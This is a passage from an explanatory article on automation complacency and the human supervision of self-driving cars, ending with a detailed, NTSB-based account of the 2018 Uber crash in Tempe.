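Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000. A supervisor with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and should look less often at a source that rarely fails. Even a supervisor who divides their attention perfectly will miss some signals while looking elsewhere, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. On this view, supervisors are complacent only if they check less often than the optimal rate. Calling them complacent without knowing that rate is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*) when the fault may lie in the design of the system.

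The objection has some merit for the 1993 experiments. An undetected malfunction stayed on the gauge for only ten seconds. Someone who recognised every malfunction they saw would catch a third of them by glancing at the gauges every 30 seconds, and about 83% by glancing every 12 seconds. These are almost exactly the detection rates of the two groups, so the whole difference could have come from how often people looked. We can't say which group had the better policy without knowing how much each glance worsened their performance on the manual tasks.

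A small example shows how the best rate changes as a machine improves. Suppose a fault stays visible for one minute. The supervisor is busy with other work and glances at the machine at random moments, *n* times a minute on average. The chance of missing a fault is then e⁻ⁿ. Let each glance cost one unit of lost work and each missed fault cost 1,000 units. If λ is the number of faults per minute, the average cost per minute is:

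cost = n + 1,000 λ e⁻ⁿ

The cost is lowest when the miss rate, e⁻ⁿ, equals 1 ÷ (1,000 λ). If that fraction is 1 or more, not looking is best. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for a supervisor who bears only a tenth of the cost of a miss, or 100 units.

| Faults | Best glances per minute, full cost | Faults missed | Best glances per minute, a tenth of the cost | Faults missed |
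|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 minutes | 4.6 | 1% | 2.3 | 10% |
| One in 100 minutes | 2.3 | 10% | 0 | 100% |
| One in 500 minutes | 0.7 | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| One in 1,000 minutes | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A supervisor who bears the full consequences does nothing wrong in any row. One fault still gets through every 1,000 minutes in all four rows, although the machine has become a hundred times more reliable. The entire benefit of the better machine is that the supervisor can give more attention to other work. Further improvements reduce the number of faults that get through only after the supervisor has stopped looking altogether.

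The exact cancellation depends on glances being random. A supervisor who looked at exact one-minute intervals would catch every fault at a cost of one unit a minute, which would be worthwhile until faults became rarer than one in 1,000 minutes. People who fit their glances around other work are unlikely to be that regular. Whether glances are random or regular, under the best policy the miss rate eventually rises because the machine has improved.

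When the supervisor bears a tenth of the harm from a missed fault, one fault gets through every 100 minutes in the first two rows, ten times as many as before. This supervisor is also behaving rationally, but only from their own point of view. A safety driver is in a similar position. After a missed failure, the driver could lose their job, get a criminal record and feel a great deal of guilt, but a pedestrian could die. Looking at a phone might therefore be a reasonable risk for the driver but a terrible one for the pedestrian.

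So Moray and Inagaki's standard is incomplete until somebody says whose costs count. It also requires a failure rate, which a supervised trial is supposed to measure. A driver who has seen no failures for a month can't tell whether the car fails once in two months or once in ten years, and those rates call for very different amounts of watching.

Their argument does correct the common mistake of simply blaming the supervisor for complacency. If the rate of checking that is best for the supervisor is too low to protect the public, telling the supervisor to be less complacent will not help much. The employer would have to change the trade-off, for instance by removing competing tasks so that the supervisor gives up less with each look at the road.

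### Is complacency a folk concept?

In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticized the concept of complacency more broadly. They called it a *folk model*, an everyday idea that seems to explain something but only replaces one large term with another. A scientific explanation would break complacency down into smaller things that researchers could measure. *Complacency*, an entry in the online aviation-safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, summarizes the criticism that the term creates an illusion of understanding what causes risk. For example, an investigator infers from a missed warning that the pilot was complacent, then gives complacency as the reason the pilot missed it.

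Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005 and found that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of them. A label this common may describe a real and widespread problem, or investigators may use it when they have no better explanation. Aerossurance, which reports the figure, also raises the second possibility.

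In May 2015 a track crew near Doncaster had a close call with a train while walking back to work after lunch. They had walked the other way earlier without incident while trains were running, so they assumed the return would be safe too. The whole team agreed that they had been complacent, but that label is less useful than knowing that the earlier walk had led them to misjudge the risk.

Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed in 2012 that investigators should ask instead whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. The distinction would also help with safety drivers. A driver who doesn't realise that the software can miss a pedestrian needs to know more about the software. One who knows but still looks away may need different working conditions or closer supervision.

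Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to the critics in 2008. They mainly defended three related concepts: situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure each of these separately from performance and use them to make predictions that could prove false. The laboratory record on complacency supports this reply to some extent. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that computer help would make people miss more conflicts, and the prediction failed, which could not have happened if the idea were purely circular. Parasuraman and colleagues then predicted when complacency would appear, and it did.

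The charge is stronger against accident investigations than against experiments. An experimenter can compare how people perform with and without automation, but an investigator has one accident and usually no record of how often the person checked the system on days when nothing happened. Most of the experiments were also open to the charge, though, because they counted missed failures but not how often people checked the system.

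Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, tried to define complacency more strictly. They call a person complacent if the person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than some standard or best rate, and visibly harms the system's performance as a result. This definition incorporates much of Moray and Inagaki's objection, although someone still has to set the standard.

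Their review concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. They treated it as closely related to *automation bias*, in which people follow a computer's wrong advice or fail to act because it has given no warning. In their model, both result from where people direct their attention, which depends on the person, the situation and the automation.

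The model also includes a feedback loop. When someone skips a check and nothing bad happens, they become more willing to skip the next one. Noticing a failure makes them more inclined to check again. But someone who rarely checks will notice few failures, so they may keep skipping checks until a failure is too serious to overlook.

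## Early trials of self-driving cars, 2012 to early 2018

In 2012, more than five years before the Tempe crash, developers of self-driving cars began to see how people behave when they use a potentially dangerous machine for weeks.

### Google's commuters

By August 2012, Google's test cars, usually with two people aboard, had driven more than 300,000 miles without an accident under computer control. That month, Google announced in a blog post, *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels*, that members of the project team would soon use the cars alone, for example to commute, leaving one person to watch each car. Google called this change "an important milestone".

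That autumn, Google also lent cars to employees from outside the project, which later became Waymo. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the terms. Volunteers drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged into traffic themselves and then switched on the self-driving feature. They had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew a camera was filming them. According to the project's leader, Chris Urmson, the 100 volunteers each had two hours of training.

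The volunteers loved the cars. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But the cameras showed that people weren't keeping their promise to watch the road. In his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, Urmson described a man who noticed that his phone was low on power. While the car travelled at 65 mph, he turned round to get a laptop from his bag, turned round again for a cable, and plugged in the phone.

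Waymo first released some of the videos publicly in October 2017. They showed people napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with phones at up to 56 mph, as Dave (2017) reported in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*. In 2020 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that Google had warned volunteers it would take the car away from anyone who stopped paying attention. By his account, the company ended the project "after just a few weeks" because of what it had seen (Crider, 2020).

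Waymo's post dates the trial to autumn 2012, while Urmson dated it to 2013. Krafcik joined only in 2015, so he was retelling what colleagues had seen.

More seriously, the public accounts describe striking clips but don't report how many of the 100 volunteers looked away, how often or for how long, or what share of the system's failures they missed. As late as May 2014, Google's cars had not crashed into anything under their own control, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google self-driving car*. The videos therefore don't show anyone missing a dangerous failure, though the people in them probably would have missed one.

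Google tried to keep people attentive with clear instructions, signed promises, cameras and the threat of a penalty, but some still fell asleep or picked up their phones. The participants were commuters with little training and plenty of other things to do, so professional supervisors might have done better.

### Why Google gave up on a human backup

Waymo attributed the lapses to human nature, saying that "people trust technology very quickly once they see it works." It also worried about how to keep drivers engaged enough to take control when needed, which it called the Handoff Problem. It cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and an NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take over. At highway speed, a car travels more than a quarter of a mile in 17 seconds. A driver who takes the wheel may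 also not know what is happening around the car, which Krafcik later described as having "lost contextual awareness" (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2017).

The volunteers had to watch the road constantly, like a Level 2 driver, and the videos show that some of them didn't. But by 2017 Waymo said the design it had rejected sounded an alert when the driver needed to take over, which is closer to Level 3. A Level 3 user is allowed to look away, so the videos alone aren't evidence against that design. The case against it depends on whether the car can warn a distracted person early enough for them to take over.

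Google had other reasons for its decision. Waymo wanted to serve people who can't drive. Urmson also argued that driver-assistance systems would not gradually turn into self-driving cars, because the two have to treat uncertainty differently. If a pedestrian might be about to step into the road, a self-driving car can slow down and check again, but an assistance system that braked on a mere possibility would annoy its driver.

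Urmson drew a broader lesson from the trial: "The better the technology gets, the less reliable the driver is going to get." The laboratory research gives this some support, but Google's trial did not test it, because the volunteers' car was already good on the first day and they used it for only a few weeks. The videos can show that people don't watch a good car closely enough, but not that they would have watched a worse one more closely.

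### Ford's engineers

Ford's test engineers resembled paid safety drivers, since they were trained and their job was to observe the car. In February 2017 Bloomberg reported that they were dozing off. According to the story, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Snoozing While Cruising Argues for Full Autonomy in Vehicles* (2017), Ford tried to rouse them with bells, buzzers, warning lights, vibrating seats and shaking steering wheels, and put a second engineer in the car to watch the first, but none of this solved the problem.

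Ford said in a statement to the website Autoblog that reports of its engineers falling asleep while testing were "inaccurate". Brzozowski (2017) pointed out in *Ford Denies Report That Engineers Are Dozing In Self-Driving Test Cars* that the company did not address the alarms. Ford did acknowledge that a highly but not fully automated car could give its driver a false sense of security.

It is uncertain whether anyone fell asleep, because the claim about dozing was in the Bloomberg reporter's own words and was denied. But Raj Nair, Ford's head of product development, said on the record that the engineers, who were trained observers, struggled to maintain "situational awareness". He also said it was human nature to trust the vehicle more and more.

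Ford also tried sensors that tracked drivers' eyes and facial expressions to judge whether they were ready to take over. Drivers felt the car was constantly reminding them to pay attention, or "yelling at you all the time," as Nair put it.

### The Williston crash

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, hit the side of a truck that was turning left across its path, killing the Tesla's driver, who was alone in the car. He was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steered the car within its lane and controlled its speed. He was a customer rather than a tester, but he too had to supervise the system.

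NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) draws on an unusually detailed record of the trip from the car's data. Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. The longest gap between warnings without a detected touch was nearly six minutes. The driver's last action was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. He didn't brake or steer away, although he and the truck driver both had enough time to see the danger and act. Autopilot was not designed to recognise crossing traffic, and it did not detect the truck.

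The car used small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was paying attention. Above 45 mph, if it detected no such force for between one and five minutes, it displayed a message to hold the wheel. If the driver didn't respond, it sounded a chime and then a louder one. On this trip it displayed the message seven times and sounded the first chime six times, but it never sounded the second, apparently because the driver had learned to do just enough to keep the warnings from escalating.

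The NTSB concluded that force on the steering wheel was a poor measure of engagement, because a person can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It found that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for so long. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the system gave him "far too much leeway", according to Good Morning America.

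Investigators inferred overreliance from how the driver had used Autopilot, including the long hands-off periods and his use of it on roads for which Tesla did not intend it. This is reasonable evidence that he trusted the system too much, but it doesn't show what he was doing in the last two minutes. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue, alcohol or drugs, and no sign that he was using a phone, although damage made their examination of his phone and one laptop inconclusive. They stated separately that they could not determine why he was inattentive.

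In September 2016, Tesla changed its warnings to drivers who took their hands off the wheel. Above 45 mph, the first message now came after two minutes, or three if the car was following another vehicle. A driver who received three warnings lost the steering feature for an hour or until the next restart. A planned European rule was stricter, with a visual warning after 15 seconds and a controlled shutdown after a minute.

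In September 2017, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers find ways to "more effectively sense the driver's level of engagement" and alert drivers who were not engaged (recommendation H-17-42). Cadillac's 2018 Super Cruise already used an infrared camera on the steering column to track the driver's head, as an alternative to measuring force on the wheel. Such a camera can detect someone searching the back seat, but the gauge experiments showed that a person can face the right way and still miss a failure.

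In March 2019, another Tesla driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, when his car passed under a truck in much the same way. The NTSB again concluded that the driver had failed to react because overreliance on automation had made him inattentive.

### Remove the human or manage them

Car makers drew opposite conclusions from these experiences about whether to rely on a person as backup. Ford, Waymo and Volvo wanted to skip products that did. Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride services by 2021, but later abandoned the plan. In December 2017 it still intended to bypass systems such as Autopilot and Super Cruise, according to Fortune (2017). Audi, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and General Motors thought drivers could take over if the car managed the handover well.

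Much of the disagreement was about how much notice a driver needed to take over. Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which supplied several of these companies, thought a person could even sleep if the car gave 30 seconds' notice. Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said research showed that a distracted person needed two minutes or more, and that no sensor had the range to give that much warning. At 65 mph, a car covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds. Audi's planned system avoided some of the difficulty by working only up to 35 mph, giving ten seconds' notice and stopping in its lane if the driver did not respond. Nidhi Kalra of the research organisation RAND told Congress that some evidence suggested Level 3 might increase crashes, but not enough to justify a ban.

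Requiring drivers to stay attentive also created a commercial problem. Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, asked why anyone would pay extra for automation that still needed their attention. Frequent reminders might keep drivers alert, but they would remove much of the benefit drivers were paying for.

The same disagreement came up outside the car industry's debates about Level 3, in an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible. Urmson argued for taking people out of the operation entirely, while Nadine Sarter, who studies how people work with automation, thought a car still needed a driver who could intervene.

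### The people still in the test cars

Google refused to sell cars that needed constant human supervision, but it still had to employ people to supervise its cars during testing, even as the cars improved. Its small prototypes, designed without a steering wheel or pedals, began driving on public roads in 2015. For these tests, Google gave them removable controls so that test drivers could take over and the cars would comply with California's rules, as Fortune (2015) reported.

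These supervisors had advantages over the commuters. Watching was their job, and Google gave them formal training with staged hazards. In *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) analysed company reports from California covering September 2014 to November 2015. When the car alerted them to a failure, test drivers at Google and Mercedes-Benz took control after about 0.83 seconds on average. That is far quicker than the five to eight seconds from Virginia Tech that worried Waymo, but the Virginia Tech figure includes the time needed to regain control safely, while the 0.83 seconds covers only taking control. Neither figure covers failures that the car doesn't detect, when the driver gets no alert.

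Reaction times rose slightly as each company's cars accumulated miles. Dixit and colleagues attributed this to growing trust, but the correlations were only 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz. Accumulated miles accounted for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times. Changes in drivers or routes could explain an effect this small.

They also found that drivers took over on their own initiative more often in months when the cars announced more failures per mile (a correlation of 0.73). They again attributed this to trust. A simpler explanation is that a car performing badly announced more failures and also gave its drivers more reasons to take over on their own.

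The reports also show that Google's test drivers rarely had to act on their own judgement. Google reported that drivers took over for safety without waiting for an alert 69 times in about 424,000 miles, or about once every 6,100 miles. At an average of 20 mph, that is roughly once every 300 hours of driving.

Google replayed takeovers in simulation to predict what would have happened if the driver had not intervened (Google, 2016). Google concluded that 13 of the 69 takeovers had prevented a collision. Replaying takeovers is a good way to identify unnecessary ones, but it can't reveal failures that the driver never responded to.

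The NTSB addressed Recommendation H-17-42 to six makers of cars with Level 2 systems, including Tesla and Volvo, so it did not directly cover safety drivers in Level 4 test cars. Companies testing those cars could decide for themselves how to monitor their safety drivers and how many to put in each car. Ford had added a second engineer, while Uber, which was testing Volvo's XC90 as a robotaxi, went from two people to one in late 2017.

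## The Tempe crash of March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, March 18, 2018, one of Uber's Volvo XC90s hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself north, and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person inside. The car had recorded its speed, its sensor readings, the software's interpretation of them and video of Vasquez. The NTSB used these records to work out what the software and Vasquez were each doing in the seconds before the crash.

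The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software had sounded an alert because it was about to switch itself off. Vasquez took the wheel three seconds later, logged the event on the tablet and switched the software back on. A television show was already streaming on her phone, so she could evidently respond to a warning while it played, but the warning before the crash came too late.

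### The last ten seconds

This timeline combines the software's log with the video of Vasquez, both from the NTSB's final report. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 35 | Speeds up because the speed limit has risen | |
| About 6 | 44 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; label: vehicle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
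| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar detects her; label: unknown object, stationary | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | 45 | Label: vehicle, stationary | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | 45 | Label: vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Label switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Label: bicycle, stationary | Still looking down |
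| 2.5 | 45 | Label: bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Label: unknown object, partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Label: bicycle, fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | 40 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
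| 0.02 | 39 | | Turns the steering wheel, which switches the software off |
| 0 | 39 | Impact | |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | Brakes |

The car detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact but did not slow down for her. It slowed a little in the last two seconds, but only to prepare for a right turn at the next junction.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes how this happened. The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each new label discarded the record of her sideways movement. The software detected the danger only when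 her current position was in the car's path.

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have treated crossing the road as a likely goal, because she was away from a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict such a crossing after tracking a person continuously.

Uber's staff knew that people crossed there and elsewhere without using crosswalks. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and they had trained on a closed course with motorised dummy pedestrians to prepare for them. Uber's software, however, was not designed to anticipate jaywalkers.

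### Why the software left emergencies to the driver

Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms. A test car that brakes violently for a hazard that isn't there can cause a crash of its own, and other vehicles already ran into Uber's cars fairly often. Of the 37 crashes and other incidents that Uber recorded in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, 25 were cases in which another vehicle hit the test car from behind. (The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.)

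The engineers therefore limited how hard the software could brake. They defined an emergency as a situation that required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) or braking that came on more abruptly than a set limit. In an emergency, the software first did nothing for one second, a delay Uber called *action suppression*. This gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, and gave the driver time to take over.

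If the hazard was still there after the one-second delay, the software calculated whether braking within its limits would prevent a collision. If so, it braked; otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It was not designed to brake as hard as it could just to make a collision less severe.

According to METRO Magazine's summary of the NTSB's preliminary findings, Uber said it disabled emergency braking under computer control to reduce the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior". In signal detection terms, Uber had given the software a strict response criterion for hard braking and relied on the safety driver to deal with the misses. That division of work is defensible if the driver is watching, but the software gave no alert when it began suppressing braking, so the driver had to notice the emergency unaided.

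The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the effect of the one-second delay. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that stretch of road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet. At the software's limit of 0.71 g, the car would still have hit Herzberg, but at about 18 mph instead of 39. Both figures are optimistic because they assume the brakes reach full force instantly. Uber also limited how abruptly the software could brake, which would have removed much of the benefit of braking immediately.

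The alert came when the car was about 12 feet from her. No driver could have used it.

### Where Vasquez was looking

The NTSB used the cabin video to measure Vasquez's glances. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg. At 45 mph, the speed limit near the crash site, a car travels a third of a mile in 26.5 seconds.

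In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, or about once every eight seconds. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The five-second glance before the crash was therefore not unusual for this trip.

The operator also looked up about once every eight seconds, which might have been often enough in the 1993 gauge experiments, where a malfunction stayed visible for ten seconds. On Mill Avenue, a glance at the road could have helped only during a much shorter period, and she was looking down, in a single look, for almost all of it.

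Records from the streaming service show that Vasquez's account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. The Tempe police concluded that she looked up only half a second before impact (Sperling, 2018, *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu Before Fatal Self-Driving*), while the NTSB puts it at about one second. By either estimate, she looked up too late to prevent the crash.

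Vasquez, however, told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her company phone was on the passenger seat, and she was using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log shows that she had not touched it since switching the software back on 19 minutes earlier, and that it had displayed nothing that needed her input. The video also shows her taking a phone out of a backpack before the drive and placing it at the bottom of the centre console.

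The phone was out of the camera's view where she had put it. The NTSB inferred from the phone's position, the direction of her gaze and the streaming records that she was watching it. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but it does not show what was on the screen during each glance.

The timing suggests that the vigilance decrement was not the main problem. Attention that fades over time is normally present at the start, but the show began about three minutes before the car reached public roads. The 26.5-second glance came about 15 minutes into the trip. Tiredness is also an unlikely cause, because Vasquez had the chance to sleep for seven hours the previous night, started work at 7:30 p.m., and had been driving for about 45 minutes, including the time in Uber's garage.

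### What an attentive driver could have done

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The range depends on when the driver would first have seen her. When the radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was nearing the end of a curve, where drivers do not usually look far outside their own lane. The car reached the straight section of road 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the crash site. By then Herzberg had entered the lane next to the car's, where a driver would normally be looking.

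Stopping from 44 mph takes about 2.1 seconds at the braking rate police measured. The NTSB subtracted this from the time remaining, which left 3.5 seconds from the first detection or 1.9 seconds from the start of the straight. This method is cautious because a braking car takes longer than an unbraked one to reach the same point, so a driver could have started braking somewhat later and still stopped short of the pedestrian.

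Darkness doesn't seem to explain the crash either. Herzberg becomes visible in the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it much brighter than it looks in the video. They also found that nothing would have blocked Vasquez's view of Herzberg from the moment the car detected her.

The police ran their own test four days after the crash. An officer driving the same Volvo could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for, so the figure is less informative than it sounds.

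The estimate of two to four seconds is for an attentive driver, and even an attentive supervisor has a harder task. The driver of an ordinary car brakes on seeing a person in the road. A safety driver must also decide whether the car is about to brake on its own, and may wait a moment to find out. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, criticizes the police report for ignoring evidence that people supervising self-driving cars perform worse. The lower end of the NTSB's range would leave a supervisor who hesitated little time to spare. Vasquez, however, did not hesitate in this way, because she was looking down for nearly all of the time available.

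### The second person in the car

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other, called an "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and recorded anything unusual. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the tagger also called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the base.

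In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that let the driver log an event with one or two taps, and it told investigators that one person could now do both tasks. It also said the change let it increase the number of test cars. Fortune (2018), citing The New York Times, noted that some employees objected on safety grounds.

The tablet made logging easier, but the person behind the wheel had not had to log anything before, so the task gave them more to do and a reason to look away from the road.

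The NTSB thought the second person had helped watch the road and reminded the driver what the job required. The first benefit is uncertain, because a tagger looking at a laptop might have missed Herzberg too, and Ford reportedly found that adding a second engineer did not solve its own problem with inattention. The second benefit is easier to believe in this case, because few people would stream a television show for 40 minutes with a colleague beside them.

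In a statement attached to the final report, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that Uber had dropped the observer partly because "everything was going so well", and called this automation complacency in the company itself. The evidence doesn't support this explanation very well, since the body of the report gives only Uber's two reasons, the simpler tablet and the larger number of cars. Still, a good record could make managers relax just as it does drivers.

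By March 2018 Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to company documents described in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018). Waymo had reported nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California the year before. The two companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, so the ratio between these figures means little. Even so, a car that needs help every 13 miles still needs a second supervisor.

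### Volvo's automatic brakes

The XC90 came from the factory with a collision-avoidance system, City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and then brake by itself. With Volvo's help, Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on.

Both companies gave technical reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system could misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing that December.

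After the crash, Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded. Nobody knew Herzberg's exact movements, so Volvo ran 20 variations with slightly different walking speeds and angles. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. The car did not always need to stop, because slowing down gave Herzberg time to walk clear.

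Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety was supposed to avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. However, independent evidence supports the result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

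Volvo's system would have begun braking only about 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, a time in which the car travelled about 13 feet. Much of the difference between the two systems was in their response, because Volvo's would have braked hard while Uber's waited.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Regulators had no rule against this because federal safety standards did not require automatic braking.

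### Cameras that nobody watched

Each Uber test car had a camera pointing at the safety driver, and managers could review the recordings. They told the NTSB that they rarely did so, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber said it also made random checks, but it could not document how often, because it kept a record only when a check found something wrong. Those records include cases of other drivers using their phones.

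Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched video of Vasquez before the crash, and her supervisor did not mention watching any. No colleague had reported her, she had never been disciplined, and she had received a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017. Uber awarded the bonus for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which it could judge without checking whether she watched the road. Her good record was therefore very weak evidence that she supervised the car well.

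The cameras had become more important because each car now had only one person in it. A colleague in the passenger seat could no longer notice a driver using a phone and report it, so nobody was likely to find out unless a manager reviewed the video.

Uber's written rules banned hand-held phones, and a poster beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe warned against using a phone in the driver's seat. But the ban was part of a longer booklet of policies, and Vasquez had signed only a general agreement to follow the rules. The self-driving division had no operational safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management.

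### 73 runs and 50,000

Vasquez had both training and experience. Uber hired her in June 2017 and gave her a three-week course that July, which covered the software's limits, emergency manoeuvres and hazards such as jaywalkers. She started in the two-person system and retrained to work alone on October 25, 2017. By the night of the crash she had spent 234 hours driving Uber's test cars, 152 of them in self-driving mode.

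The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Landsberg thought her 73 successful trips explained how she could spend so much time looking at a phone, and the final report also cited automation complacency.

But people typically become complacent when a system rarely fails, and Uber's car failed often. The operator's 73 runs covered about 820 miles. If they were typical of Uber's testing in Arizona, she would have intervened about 60 times. On the night of the crash, the software had already handed control back to her once.

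One possible explanation is that Vasquez had learned which failures to expect. Wakabayashi reports that the cars had trouble in construction zones and next to tall vehicles such as large trucks. A driver who knows this can watch closely in those places and relax on an open road at night. That driver may intervene often and still never see the car fail to brake for a pedestrian. In that case, vigilance would depend more on how often a particular dangerous failure occurs than on the total number of failures. No one has direct evidence that Vasquez reasoned this way.

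The gauge experiments suggest a simpler explanation, that a competing task can undermine supervision even when failures are frequent. Vasquez had chosen her own competing task, had no colleague beside her and was unlikely to be caught.

Uber's software was still poor by the standards of its competitors, so Tempe is an imperfect example of supervisors losing vigilance because a system has become very good. The crash shows that a supervisor can stop watching well before a system is reliable, so supervision may be an inadequate safeguard even early in a trial.

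### One person behind every safeguard

Several of Uber's decisions each had a reasonable technical or practical motive. Suppressing hard braking prevented dangerous false alarms, switching off Volvo's system avoided conflicting commands, and the tablet made a second person seem unnecessary. But they all made the car depend more on the driver, and Uber did little to check that the driver was paying attention. The safeguards no longer backed one another up, so a single lapse could defeat all of them.

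Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to ISHN, a workplace safety trade magazine. The day after the NTSB adopted its findings, he told a Senate committee that he remained concerned about the many other companies doing similar tests (*Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2019).

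### The probable cause

The NTSB identifies an accident's probable cause and contributing factors to help prevent similar accidents, and does not assign fault or legal liability. It ruled out Vasquez's licence, driving experience and knowledge of the software as factors, along with fatigue, impairment by alcohol or drugs, and the mechanical condition of the car. Nobody had tested her for alcohol or drugs, despite Uber's policy of testing after a crash, but a police specialist who examined her at the scene saw no reason to test her.

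The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated driving system because she was visually distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip.

It named three contributing factors at Uber's self-driving division:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
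- a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency

It described all three as consequences of the division's "inadequate safety culture".

The NTSB also listed two factors outside the company. It found that Herzberg, whose blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, crossed the road outside a crosswalk while impaired, and that the Arizona Department of Transportation's oversight of automated vehicle testing was insufficient. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission or submit a safety plan before testing a self-driving car with a person inside.

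## The dispute over cause and blame, 2018 to 2023

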